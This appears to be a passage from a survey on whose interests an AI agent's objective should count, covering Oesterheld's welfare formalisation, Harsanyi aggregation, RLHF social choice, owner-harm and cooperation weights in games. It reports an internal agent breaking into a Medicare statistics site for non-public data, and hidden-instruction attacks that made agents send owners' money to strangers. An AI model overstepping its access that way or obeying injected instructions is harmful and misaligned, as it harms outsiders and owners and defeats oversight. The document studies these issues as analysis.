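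The result still depends on the prior. Under Solomonoff's prior, one possible device is a program that works out what an agent would do, so describing an agent as a device never takes a description much longer than that program. Orseau and colleagues also consider a prior that penalises slow programs. If this prior doesn't count the time agent explanations spend on planning, everything may look like an agent, so they suggest a heavier penalty on complicated goals.

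Researchers also cannot exclude stones by asking whether they can be described in terms of goals. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) prove in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* that every system has an interpretation in terms of beliefs and desires, though it may be trivial.

*Discovering Agents* (2022) uses causal experiments to identify which variables in a system are decisions and which are the objectives those decisions serve. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) gives the related definition by Kenton and colleagues, on which agents are systems that would adapt their policy if they knew that their decisions affected the world differently. A simple thermostat fails this test because, if someone connected it to a cooler instead of a heater, it would keep switching the cooler on in a cold room. This criterion is clearer than Oesterheld's, but it requires someone to have already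 divided the world into variables.

In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) is willing to give thermostats a tiny amount of moral weight, but would rather thwart ten million of them than let one mouse shiver for 30 seconds. Tomasik also asks whether microscopic processes might outweigh everything else because there are so many of them, and replies that complexity plausibly adds moral weight. Oesterheld's prior has the opposite tendency because it gives simple goals a higher initial probability, so anyone who agreed with Tomasik would have to add moral weight as a separate factor.

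A later proposal by Vanessa Kosoy restricts the list instead. Soto (2022) explains in *Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA, distilled* that the AI infers goals with a similar penalty on complexity. If Alice takes an apple, a pomegranate, a strawberry and a tomato from a basket, the AI favors the simpler goal "pick red things" over one that lists the four items. The AI then considers only agents that could have prevented it from existing, and selects its human user from among them. It would ignore blank space, but it may need a rough model of what a human is to select the user, in which case programmers would still be supplying part of the list.

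### Overlapping agents

The sum covers every finite set of cells, so it separately counts a person, the person without one fingernail, and the person together with a chair. If a pattern of 100 cells works equally well with any one or two cells missing, it contributes 1 + 100 + 4,950 = 5,051 versions of nearly the same agent. A larger pattern would have more versions and therefore more weight, for no moral reason. Oesterheld has no rule for removing such duplicates.

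Tomasik raises a related problem with companies and nations. They act like agents with goals of their own, so a preference utilitarian might count their members twice. Tomasik is inclined not to care about them separately from the people in them, but might change this view on further reflection.

### Scale and zero point

The functions u and 2u represent the same preferences, but 2u counts twice as much in the sum. Oesterheld says the formalisation makes this problem explicit but does not solve it, and hopes that treating every structure alike makes the result fair enough.

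Oesterheld mentions the option of limiting all utilities to the interval from 0 to 1. Some limit seems necessary, because 10¹⁰⁰ × u_lamp takes only slightly longer to describe than u_lamp and would outweigh every ordinary preference. But a common scale also has odd results. Tomasik imagines a creature whose only two possible lives contain 62 or 63 cookies. On a normalised scale, the extra cookie counts as much as the difference, for somebody else, between a fulfilling life and being tortured to death.

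The constant functions also affect the result, although they were meant to be irrelevant. In the lamp example, indifference had a utility of 0, but a function that is always 0.5 expresses indifference equally well. If this function replaces u₀, the pattern's welfare is 0.82 with the lamp on and 0.18 with it off. A completely indifferent stone in the same place has a welfare of 0.5, which is higher than the pattern's welfare when its preference is frustrated.

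If the constant is 0 and no utilities are negative, however, even the most frustrated agent counts as no worse than a stone. Tomasik, by contrast, thinks creating an unfulfilled preference is clearly bad. The constant therefore acts as a baseline that somebody has to choose, much like the default utility in Beckers and colleagues' definition.

Kosoy and Appel face a similar difficulty in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which presents their theory of agents embedded in physics. The theory requires that running more computations never makes the world worse, so the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome. Kosoy calls this consequence odd.

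### Why nobody can compute it

No algorithm can compute Solomonoff's prior exactly. Even with a simpler prior, a grid of 10 by 10 cells contains about 10³⁰ sets of cells at each time step. Applying the formula to the real world would require translating it into the actual laws of physics and having complete information about every particle.

The sum can also be infinite or depend on the order of its terms. To compare two histories, Oesterheld proposes subtracting the second from the first term by term. If the differences add up to a positive number, the first history is better. If no such comparison works, the two may be incomparable or about equally good.

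The likelihoods are also unfinished, because they require a theory of what a rational agent would do, and philosophers disagree about that. Oesterheld acknowledges these limits and calls the formalisation a first step that others may have to revise or discard. Nobody can run the formalisation, so it is hard to check how far its verdicts differ from ordinary moral judgments.

### From preferences to feelings

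Some utilitarians care about how people feel, not whether they get what they want. Oesterheld, in *Towards a Formalization of Hedonic Well-being in Physicalist World Models* (2018), adapts the formula to a view called attitudinal hedonism, on which happiness is the belief that one's preferences are satisfied. For an agent a at time step i, hedonic welfare is

H(a@i) = Σ P(u | a@i) × E[u(h) | a], summed over all u.

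The only change is to replace u(h) with E[u(h) | a], the utility that someone would expect if they knew only the agent's present physical state, including its memories. Oesterheld's example is Anna, whose main goal is to preserve the environment. She has read books, studied statistics and visited the Arctic, and her brain contains traces of all this. If those traces indicate that the environment is in a bad state, Anna is unhappy according to the formula, whatever state the environment is actually in.

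In the lamp example, suppose that the lamp has a 90 percent chance of staying on throughout a history that contains the black-white-black pattern. The pattern's hedonic welfare is then 0.64 × 0.9 ≈ 0.58. If someone turns the lamp off without changing the pattern, its preference welfare falls from 0.64 to 0, but its hedonic welfare stays at 0.58. An AI system that maximised hedonic welfare would therefore have no reason to keep the lamp on for the pattern's sake, as long as the pattern showed no trace of the change.

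Tomasik describes a similar choice between the two views. Someone left alone with a friend's private diary could read it without the friend ever finding out. Doing so would violate the friend's preference but wouldn't make the friend feel any worse.

Switching to feelings doesn't shorten the list of agents, because both formulas use the same posterior. It also requires a probability for every possible history, to work out what the agent's state indicates. Oesterheld lists further problems:

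- A body contains information that its owner can't access. If it shows signs of an undetected disease, the formula treats the person as if they knew they were ill.
- People draw bad conclusions from what they do know. Bob's knowledge of accident rates implies a 0.01 percent chance of dying in a car crash next year, but he thinks he is an unusually good driver and puts it at 0.0001 percent. He is happier than the formula implies.
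- Old beliefs count as much as new ones, although winning the lottery makes people much happier at first than it does years later.

To deal with inaccessible information, Oesterheld suggests looking at the algorithm an organism runs instead of its whole physical state, but it is hard to say which algorithm a physical object is running. Solving the lottery problem might require focusing on recent changes in belief, and then one would have to decide which earlier structure was the same person. Daswani and Leike's definition handles changes more easily because it bases happiness on how far rewards and observations differ from what the agent expected. However, it applies only to agents that learn from rewards, so one must first identify the agent and its rewards.

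## Weighing users against third parties

Nobody can compute Oesterheld's sum over every structure in the universe, so the designer of a working agent needs a much shorter list of individuals. The shortest useful list contains only the user. An agent with this list can serve the user perfectly while harming everyone else, because its objective doesn't count losses to outsiders, which economists call externalities.

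The legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that aligning one agent with one person is "too narrow" a goal. Kolt imagines a user who tells an agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. The agent might please the user while charging some customers unfairly high prices or stocking products that do great environmental damage. Kolt notes that the law already covers agents who serve several people, such as a trustee who must treat all beneficiaries impartially. One legal remedy is to get everyone's informed consent, but this is unworkable for a system with millions of users. Kolt wants agents to promote a wider set of interests but does not specify whose.

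Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, are less worried. They think software interfaces and alignment training can already prevent much of the harm, but that alignment still lacks a duty of loyalty. They quote a standard legal text, according to which agency usually involves three parties: the agent, the principal it works for, and the third parties it deals with. Those third parties include an overcharged customer, but not someone who lives downstream of a supplier's factory.

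Competition doesn't remove the problem either. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Gabor Pinter, 2026) models AI agents that divert some computing capacity from useful work, which raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm. When a firm decides how much AI capacity to install, it considers its own exposure to that loss but ignores how much its decision adds to everyone's risk.

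On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that this was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models, and that its task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another agency, it retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare site. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient-level records. The government learned of the breach only in September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the direct implications as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable".

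This didn't serve the user perfectly, since the user presumably didn't want a break-in. But the harm fell on an outsider who wasn't mentioned in the task, much as the drivers weren't mentioned in the order to fill a pothole.

### Harsanyi's theorem

An objective that covers several people needs a rule for combining their interests. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi argued that only one form of rule is compatible with three premises:

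1. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory. A lottery is a set of outcomes with probabilities.
2. The preferences of the planner, who decides for everyone, satisfy them too.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the planner. This is called Pareto indifference.

*Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* gives the axioms in plain words. One axiom, independence, is that if one prospect is better than another, mixing each with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better.

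The conclusion is that the planner's utility W is a weighted sum of the individual utilities, plus a constant:

W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + c.

By the third premise, two lotteries that give everyone the same expected utilities must be equally good for the planner, so W depends only on those n numbers. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, everyone's expected utility is halfway between its values under the two, and by the second premise so is the planner's. A biased coin gives a weighted average instead, with the same weights for everyone and the planner. Only a weighted sum of the n numbers plus a constant behaves this way for every bias. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) notes that Harsanyi's own proof contained a mistake, which led later writers to supply various new proofs.

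If the planner must also prefer any change that helps someone and hurts nobody, every weight is positive. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that a rule that violates the Pareto principle only slightly is still close to a weighted sum. Disagreement about facts is more damaging. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) points out that the theorem fails when people use their own subjective probabilities. This happens, for example, when a user puts the risk to the neighbours at 1 percent and the neighbours put it at 10 percent.

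*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) mentions long-running disputes about the theorem's ethical meaning and about fairness. Suppose a single dose of a drug can save either of two patients. If the patients have equal weights and equal utilities, the planner is indifferent between giving the dose to one of them outright and tossing a coin. Peter Diamond objected in 1967 that the coin toss is fairer. Someone who agrees has to give up the independence axiom for the planner.

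Someone who accepts all of Harsanyi's premises still has to choose the weights. A planner who gives the user a weight of 1,000 and everyone else a weight of 1 satisfies these premises. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* derives equal weights, but it uses assumptions beyond Harsanyi's.

### Twelve bystanders

Suppose a user wants an earlier hospital appointment, and the agent finds a way to move the user ahead of twelve other patients. The user gains 10 and each of the twelve loses 1.

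| Objective | User +10, twelve people −1 each | Same case, user's utility doubled | User +10, one person −1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User only | 10: go ahead | 20: go ahead | 10: go ahead |
| Unweighted sum | −2: refuse | 8: go ahead | 9: go ahead |
| No-harm constraint | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |

The user and the hospital are the same in the first two cases, but doubling one person's utilities turns a refusal into permission to jump the queue. As with Oesterheld's sum, u and 2u represent the same preferences. More generally, *Measure of Morality* (2025) states that a utility function inferred from choices between lotteries is unique only up to a positive affine transformation, so au + b represents the same preferences as u for any positive a.

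Giving the user a weight of 2 has the same effect. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) notes that, in general, the weights can be absorbed into the utility functions. So a designer who simply adds up everyone's utilities has already chosen weights by choosing the units. In this example, the verdict changes once the user's weight exceeds 1.2.

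To justify the sum, someone has to claim that the user's gain is ten times as large as one patient's loss. This is an interpersonal comparison of utility, and neither person's choices can establish it. Yew-Kwang Ng defends such comparisons in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, though he says many modern economists reject them. He draws on the economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can perceive. If that is the unit, and the user gains 15 units while each patient loses one, the total is +3 and the agent goes ahead. The method gives a definite answer only under the moral assumption that one person's unit counts for as much as another's.

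The no-harm constraint avoids the comparison because it depends only on whether each person gains or loses. In the last column, it therefore protects one patient from a slight delay no matter how much the user would gain. An agent under this constraint couldn't buy the last ticket to a concert. Allowing small losses, say up to 0.5, would help, but the scale would matter again, because the designer could turn a forbidden loss of 1 into a permitted loss of 0.4 by rescaling that patient's units.

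Refusing to compare people at all does little to avoid this constraint, since an agent that makes only Pareto improvements is also bound by it.

### Learning what one person wants, or several

An agent isn't given people's utilities, so it has to infer them. An assistance game models how a robot could do this for one person. The robot and the human receive the same payoff, the human's utility, but only the human knows what it is. The robot learns from what the human does, and the human has an incentive to teach it well.

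*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang et al., 2020) extends the model to N humans. Each human has a private reward function, and the robot maximises some combination of these functions, such as their sum. The humans no longer share a goal with the robot, so they can gain by misleading it.

Suppose a robot watches two flatmates set the thermostat and then keeps the flat at the average of their settings. You want 20 degrees and your flatmate has shown it 16. If you honestly set 20, you get 18, but if you set 24, you get 20. Fickinger and colleagues tested the same strategy in a simulated grid, where a robot inferred one reward function from the pooled behaviour of two humans. Their solver chooses behaviour that demonstrates roughly twice a person's own ideal minus what the other person showed. Honest behaviour was best when the other human's goals were fairly close, but when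 the other human cared only about something else, the solver found a misleading route that served its human better.

An adaptation of a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard shows how general this is. A mechanism is called straightforward if each person has a strategy that is best whatever the others do. If the demonstrations matter little to people compared with what the robot does later, the only straightforward deterministic mechanisms are those in which the robot has just two possible courses of action and those in which one person dictates what it does.

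You have less reason to lie when lying itself makes you worse off. To set the thermostat to 24, you have to sit in an overheated room. If your discomfort grows with the square of the distance from 20, and you care equally about the demonstration and the robot's later setting, your best choice is 20.8 instead of 24. In a follow-up with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and Zhuang (2020) prove that if people earn a large enough share of the total reward through their own actions, their work reveals their preferences. This result doesn't require a dictator, and it holds even when the robot has more than two options.

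Both results concern honesty, and neither gives the robot a way to compare different people's utilities. In one of their models, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues assume that each person's utilities over the available options sum to 1. Someone who cares about only one option therefore gives it a utility of 1, while someone who likes three options equally gives each a third, however strongly either of them feels. A bystander who never meets the robot gives it no demonstrations, so isn't part of the game.

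### The social choice hidden in training

Developers commonly train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Human raters choose the better of two responses, and the developer pools their choices to train one model. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that the trained model gives each person the same expected welfare as a voting rule that picks a rater at random for each query and follows that rater's choice. The result rests on several assumptions, including that utilities are linear in a fixed set of features.

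Suppose 90 raters prefer response A by 1 unit each, 10 prefer B by 20 units each, and everyone always chooses the response they prefer. The model then gives A 90 percent of the time, although an unweighted sum of the preference strengths favours B by 200 to 90. Whoever recruited the raters set the weights by choosing whom to include, probably without realising it.

Real raters are less consistent, and the usual model assumes that they choose more consistently when they feel more strongly. This lets the strength of their preferences influence the result, but it also rewards exaggeration. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rater always gains by acting as if their preferences were stronger than they are, and always gains more by exaggerating further.

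They also define the externality that participant n imposes on participant m:

Γₙₘ = Uₘ(model trained with n) − Uₘ(model trained without n).

Suppose five raters answer a single question. Three choose A and two choose B, so the model gives A 60 percent of the time. Without one of B's supporters, it would give A 75 percent of the time. If m prefers A by 4 units, that supporter's externality on m is 4 × (0.60 − 0.75) = −0.6.

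A person can have a negative externality on others without doing anything wrong. Wojtowicz and colleagues also study a rule that maximises weighted welfare while keeping every participant above a chosen floor. The result is the same as giving extra weight to those who would otherwise fall below it, so this sort of harm constraint is another way of choosing Harsanyi's weights. They tested the rule on the choices of 2,387 people who had rated responses from language models. Both ordinary RLHF and maximising total welfare left some of these people worse off than random answers would have. The floor prevented this but somewhat lowered average welfare. Accommodating the people it protected greatly reduced everyone else's welfare, so they had large negative externalities even though they were the ones who needed protection.

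The measure also requires an estimate of what m wants, which in these experiments comes from m's own choices. The twelve hospital patients did not rate anything, so they would count only to the extent that the raters cared about them.

### The owner

An agent can also harm the party that deploys it. Zhang and Jiang (2026) argue in *Owner-Harm* that safety tests neglect this. One safety system they examined caught all 176 harmful requests in a benchmark of general crimes, but blocked only 4 of 27 attacks in which hidden instructions made an agent do things like send its owner's money to a stranger. A language model on its own did about equally well on both tests, so they attribute the system's gap to its rules, which were written for particular tools.

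Their definition compares before and after. Let s₀ be the state before the agent acts, s′ the state afterwards and U the owner's utility. The agent's actions cause owner-harm if

U(s′) < U(s₀), and at least one of the actions is a cause of the change from s₀ to s′.

This works for a deleted database or a leaked password, but it gives the wrong result when things were already getting worse. Suppose a fault is wiping an owner's files and will destroy 100 of them, but the agent cuts the power after 30 are gone. The owner has fewer files than before, and cutting the power is one cause of exactly 30 being missing, so the definition counts the rescue as harm. Had the agent done nothing, all 100 files would be gone, but none of its actions would have caused the loss. An agent trained to avoid owner-harm in this sense would therefore learn to leave the power on. The definition can also miss harm.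 If an owner's account would have grown by $50 but the agent diverts $40, the owner still ends up $10 richer, so the definition counts no harm. Comparing the outcome with that of a default action, instead of with an earlier state, corrects both errors.

Owners and third parties can also have opposed interests. In one of Zhang and Jiang's cases, Air Canada's chatbot committed the airline to refund terms it hadn't authorised. The airline lost roughly what the customer gained, so this counts as a harm under the definition even though the unweighted gains and losses sum to about zero.

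### Animals

Harsanyi's theorem takes the list of individuals as given. Suppose the list includes people but not hens, and an agent buys eggs for a shop from one of two farms that differ only in how the hens live. If none of the people cares about that difference, the third premise requires the planner to be indifferent between the farms.

If the hens are included, the planner needs a utility function for each of them and a scale for comparing it with the customers'. An observer can infer some of a hen's preferences from its choices, such as which of two kinds of floor it prefers. But hens can't compare two responses from a language model, so under RLHF they matter only as much as the raters care about them. A strict ranking like the one in *MoralityGym* needs no scale, but only because it puts every harm to humans above any harm to hens.

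### People who would not otherwise exist

Suppose an agent manages a region's groundwater and can pump it quickly or slowly. Quick pumping makes water cheap now but scarce in a century. The choice also affects where people live, whom they meet and when they have children, so after a few generations different people are born under each plan. If the agent pumps quickly, a woman called Dana will have a hard life that is still worth living, with a utility of 4. If it pumps slowly, Dana will never exist, and someone called Eli will have a life with a utility of 9.

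Slow pumping seems better, but quick pumping doesn't make Dana worse off, because Dana would not otherwise exist. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the non-identity problem. It is awkward for any definition of harm that compares a person's life with the life that same person would otherwise have had. Richens and colleagues' formula requires Dana's utility under the default of slow pumping, where Dana doesn't exist. If that utility is 0, quick pumping causes Dana no harm and a benefit of 4.

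The definition of Beckers and colleagues uses a default utility. Suppose the default is 6, so Dana's life falls below it. Their test for causation allows a modeller to hold some actual facts fixed, including Dana's existence. If Dana's existence is held fixed, slow pumping would have given Dana a utility of 9, so quick pumping harms Dana. It isn't strict harm, because Dana would have had 0 under slow pumping if nothing were held fixed. This matches the result for the car that steers into the fence. But it depends on a model with a separate variable for Dana's existence, and on a scenario that could hardly occur, in which the region pumps slowly and Dana is born anyway.

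Adding up the utilities of whoever exists favours slow pumping, by 9 to 4, without proof that anyone was harmed. This works only if both plans lead to the same number of people. If quick pumping leads to three people with a utility of 4 each, its total is higher than slow pumping's (12 to 9), but its average is lower (4 to 9). Harsanyi's theorem doesn't settle whether to use the total or the average, because its premises apply only to lotteries for a fixed list of people.

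## Cooperation as weight on others' payoffs and agreement on fairness

Cooperation depends on what both sides choose, whereas the agent that manages a region's groundwater affects people who make no choices in response. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes problems of cooperation as situations in which agents could improve their joint welfare but can't easily do so. A specification has to turn this into an objective that each agent can maximise on its own.

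### A weight on the partner's payoff

Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, gives each agent a stake in its partner's success. Let V₁ and V₂ be the total rewards that two agents can expect, and let W be a welfare function that counts both equally. The first agent maximises

αW + (1 − α)V₁.

If W is the plain sum V₁ + V₂, this simplifies to

V₁ + αV₂.

The cooperation weight α runs from 0, where the agent ignores its partner's payoff, to 1, where it maximises the sum of both payoffs. The partner has its own weight, β. Alamdari and colleagues' caring coefficients have the same form, and both approaches assume a common scale for different individuals' payoffs.

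In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. With the weight included, an agent's options are worth:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cooperate | 3 + 3α | 5α |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + α |

An agent that puts weight α on the other player's payoff does at least as well by cooperating with a cooperator if 3 + 3α ≥ 5, which means α ≥ 2/3. It does at least as well by cooperating with a defector if 5α ≥ 1 + α, which means α ≥ 1/4. An agent with a weight of 0.5 therefore cooperates with defectors and defects against cooperators. If two such agents meet, one can end up defecting while the other cooperates, and neither would gain by switching. Their payoffs then total 5, instead of the 6 they would get from mutual cooperation.

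Hashidate (2026), in *Social Preferences and Cooperation*, derives the threshold for an agent that is unsure what its partner will do. With these payoffs, an agent that expects cooperation with probability q should cooperate if

α ≥ (1 + q) / (4 − q).

At q = 0.5 the threshold is about 0.43. In this game, the more an agent trusts its partner, the more weight it needs to put on the partner's payoff, because defecting gains 2 against a cooperator but only 1 against a defector.

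Other payoffs reverse this. Suppose each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator gets −2. A player who is sure the partner will defect then cooperates only with a weight of at least 1 on the partner's payoff, but a player who is sure the partner will cooperate needs a weight of only 1/3. Hashidate shows that if people's weights are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, there are exactly two symmetric equilibria, one where everyone cooperates and one where everyone defects. Only people's expectations differ between the two. Doubt about one's own expectations can also undo cooperation that those expectations would support.

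### How much weight a game requires

Apt and Schäfer (2011) ask a similar question about games in general in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*. They add f times the total payoff to each player's own payoff, and look for the smallest f that makes the outcome with the highest total payoff an equilibrium. This f corresponds to a cooperation weight of f/(1 + f). In the first prisoner's dilemma, f is 2, so the weight is again 2/3.

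A larger group can raise or lower the required weight. If each cooperator gives up 1 and every other player gains 3 as a result, their formula translates into a weight of 1/3 for two players and 1/30 for eleven, since each sacrifice helps more people. In a public goods game, players pay into a fund that a central authority doubles and divides equally. The required weight rises from 1/3 with four players to 4/9 with ten, because each contributor gets back a smaller share. In the tragedy of the commons, where players overuse a shared resource, no weight below 1 is enough. At the best level of use, taking slightly more barely reduces the group's total payoff but still benefits whoever takes it.

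Agents can also trade shares of their rewards. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, consider contracts under which players keep a share s of their rewards and give the rest to the others. With two players, this has the same effect as placing a weight of (1 − s)/s on the other player's reward, so the players in the first prisoner's dilemma can keep at most 60 percent if they are to cooperate. Purely selfish agents would cooperate under such a contract, but they need a common currency and a way to enforce the agreement.

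*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) measured the required share in simulated worlds too complex to solve by hand. In one, seven learning agents pick apples, which grow back more slowly when fewer are left. Their total reward averaged 295 when each agent's stake in every other agent was a third of its stake in itself, and 540 when the ratio was 0.4. In another world, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, the total was highest at a ratio of 0.5.

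In one run of the river experiment, an agent learned to clean full-time. It picked no apples, and its reward came from its share of the others' rewards. Under Baumann's formula the same agent might clean just as much, but its own payoff would be zero, because a weight on others' payoffs changes the agent's objective without transferring any reward to it.

In *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026) make the related objection that maximising the plain sum can require extreme sacrifices from one person. They replace payoffs with their logarithms, so the agent maximises log(own payoff) + α log(partner's payoff), and a loss counts for more when someone has little left.

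Logarithms need positive numbers, so we add 1 to every payoff in the first prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating with a cooperator then takes a weight of 0.29, and cooperating with a defector takes 0.63. An agent with a weight of 0.5 now cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, which is a much better pattern. But if we add 10 instead of 1, the thresholds become 0.55 and 0.31, and the bad pattern returns. With the sum, adding a constant to all payoffs leaves the thresholds unchanged. Anyone who uses logarithms therefore has to justify their choice of zero point, much as Beckers and colleagues have to justify a default utility.

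Baumann assumes that total welfare rises with both agents' weights, but leaves the proof for later. Hill, Brown and Paarporn (2024), in *Conditions for Altruistic Perversity in Two-Strategy Population Games*, found cases in large populations where altruists lower it. In their example, mutual cooperation pays 21, mutual defection 20, a lone defector gets 22 and a lone cooperator gets 1. If everyone is selfish, everyone defects and gets 20. If a share u of the population cooperates, the average payoff is

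18u² − 17u + 20,

which is lowest, at about 16, when 47 percent cooperate. At that point, one more or one fewer cooperator makes no difference to the average, so altruists who consider only the effect of their own choice have no reason to change. The population can get stuck there, 20 percent worse off than if nobody had cared. This equilibrium is fragile, because any small shift gives the altruists a reason to keep moving in the same direction. It can arise only if at least 47 percent of the population are altruists.

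### Altruism, coordination and obedience

Agents can cooperate without altruism if they expect to meet again. Suppose both agents in the first prisoner's dilemma have a weight of 0, and each will stop cooperating for good after a single defection. An agent that defects gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good as defecting if the chance of another round is always at least one half. If both know which round is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and so none in the round before, and so on back to the first.

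Altruism can also fail to produce cooperation. An agent with a weight of 0.7 always cooperates, so a partner that always defects gets 5 every round while the agent gets nothing. Baumann proposes that the agent estimate its partner's weight and adopt roughly the same one, as a graded version of tit-for-tat. The agent can estimate the weight from its partner's actions or from its own rewards.

This can make well-meaning agents less cooperative. Suppose an agent initially considers every value of its partner's weight β from 0 to 1 equally likely, and the partner defects even though it could have counted on the agent to cooperate. The partner's weight must then be below 2/3, so the agent's average estimate falls to 1/3. An agent that copies this estimate will start defecting against cooperators, even if its partner's real weight was 0.6. Baumann suggests setting the weight slightly above the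 estimate to give the partner the benefit of the doubt, but reports no experiments with the method.

Coordination is a separate problem. Football robots that share an objective can still get in each other's way. Their interests are already identical, so putting weight on each other's payoffs only multiplies all their payoffs by the same number.

Obedience concerns the agent's relation to its owner, so a purchasing agent can follow its owner's orders perfectly and still break every informal understanding with its suppliers. By contrast, an agent that gives its partner's payoff a weight of 0.7 would disobey an order to defect against a cooperator, because the partner's 3 points count as 2.1, which is more than the owner's extra 2.

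### Cooperating at a third party's expense

Suppose two shops use pricing programs with the payoffs of the first prisoner's dilemma. Cooperating means keeping the price high, and defecting means cutting it. The shops' customers get a total of 10 if both prices are low, 6 if one is high, and 2 if both are high.

| Prices | First shop | Second shop | Customers | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
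| Both low | 1 | 1 | 10 | 12 |
| One high, one low | 0 or 5 | 5 or 0 | 6 | 11 |
| Both high | 3 | 3 | 2 | 8 |

If each program gives the other a weight of 1 and the customers a weight of 0, both keep their prices high. This is full cooperation by Baumann's measure, although the programs gain 4 in total and the customers lose 8.

Let k be the weight that each program gives the customers. If the other program's price is high, a program values keeping its own price high at 6 + 2k and cutting it at 5 + 6k. The programs therefore stop keeping both prices high once k exceeds 1/4. One program may still keep its price high while the other cuts, until k exceeds 3/4. If each program gives the customers the same weight as it gives the other program, both always cut their prices, whatever that weight is.

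Dafoe and colleagues list collusion, exclusion and coercion among the potential downsides of making AI systems better at cooperating. A higher cooperation weight makes collusion more stable. Someone who wants to prevent it has to decide who else gets a weight, which is the same decision as choosing the individuals in Harsanyi's theorem.

### When agents disagree about what is fair

Baumann's formula also assumes that the agents agree on the welfare function W. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study what happens when they don't.

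They define a bargaining problem as a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria over which the parties have conflicting preferences. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody can do better without somebody else doing worse. The prisoner's dilemma has one obvious cooperative outcome, but a bargaining problem has at least two, and different parties prefer different ones.

In the main example, two agents each choose B or S. They could be two companies' negotiating programs that have to name the same contract. If both choose B, the first gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, they get 2 each. If they choose differently, both get nothing. They could also toss a coin that both can see to decide between B and S, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average.

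| Welfare function | Both B (4, 1) | Both S (2, 2) | Coin toss (3, 1.5) | Choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utilitarian: the sum | 5 | 4 | 4.5 | B |
| Egalitarian: the lower payoff | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | S |
| Nash: the product | 4 | 4 | 4.5 | Coin toss |

All three functions are impartial, since swapping the two agents' payoffs doesn't change the result. Suppose one company trains its program to maximise the sum of the payoffs, and the other trains its program to maximise the lower payoff. Both programs count their partner's payoff as fully as their own, but the first chooses B, the second chooses S, and both companies get nothing. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement.

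Some demands are unreasonable by any of these standards. If the options were (15, 10) and (1, 11), no impartial welfare function would justify an agent's insistence on the second. In a symmetric game with outcomes (3, 2) and (2, 3), tossing a coin that both agents can see is optimal under every impartial function. Real disagreement therefore requires some asymmetry, which most negotiations have.

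Nash's product is an attractive compromise because the choice it leads to doesn't depend on the units of each agent's payoffs. If we multiply the second agent's payoffs by 4, B becomes (4, 4) and S becomes (2, 8). Maximising the sum now selects S and maximising the lower payoff selects B, the reverse of before, while maximising the product still selects the coin toss.

However, Nash's formula measures each agent's payoff relative to what that agent would get if the talks failed, which was 0 for both agents in the example. If the first agent had an outside offer worth 1, the product would be highest under a lottery that picks B 75 percent of the time. Each agent therefore gains by improving its fallback position, or by appearing to. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which divides gains in proportion to the most each agent could hope to gain, also selects the coin toss in the original example,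 but the two solutions differ in other games.

### Agents trained apart

Stastny and colleagues tested whether two learning algorithms that are good at cooperating could handle bargaining problems. Under Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), an agent accounts for how each change to its policy will affect the other agent's next change. Under approximate Markov tit-for-tat, an agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function, and switches to a punishment policy when it detects a defection.

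There were four environments:

- a repeated prisoner's dilemma;
- the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue player collect coins, and a player who takes a coin of the other's colour costs the other 2 points;
- the game with payoffs (4, 1) and (2, 2), played repeatedly;
- an asymmetric Coin Game, in which some coins need both players and benefit one of them more, while others are for a single player.

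They compared pairs of agents that had trained together with pairs that had trained separately. They scored each pair on a scale where 0 means cooperation failed and 1 means the pair reached the best possible result under at least one of the welfare functions in the test. They report average scores, not how often pairs failed.

In the first two environments, agents that had trained separately usually cooperated. In the two bargaining problems, scores fell slightly when the agents had the same welfare function and sharply when they had different ones. LOLA agents had this problem even without an assigned welfare function. In the (4, 1) and (2, 2) game, some training runs settled on B and others on S, and agents from different runs failed to coordinate.

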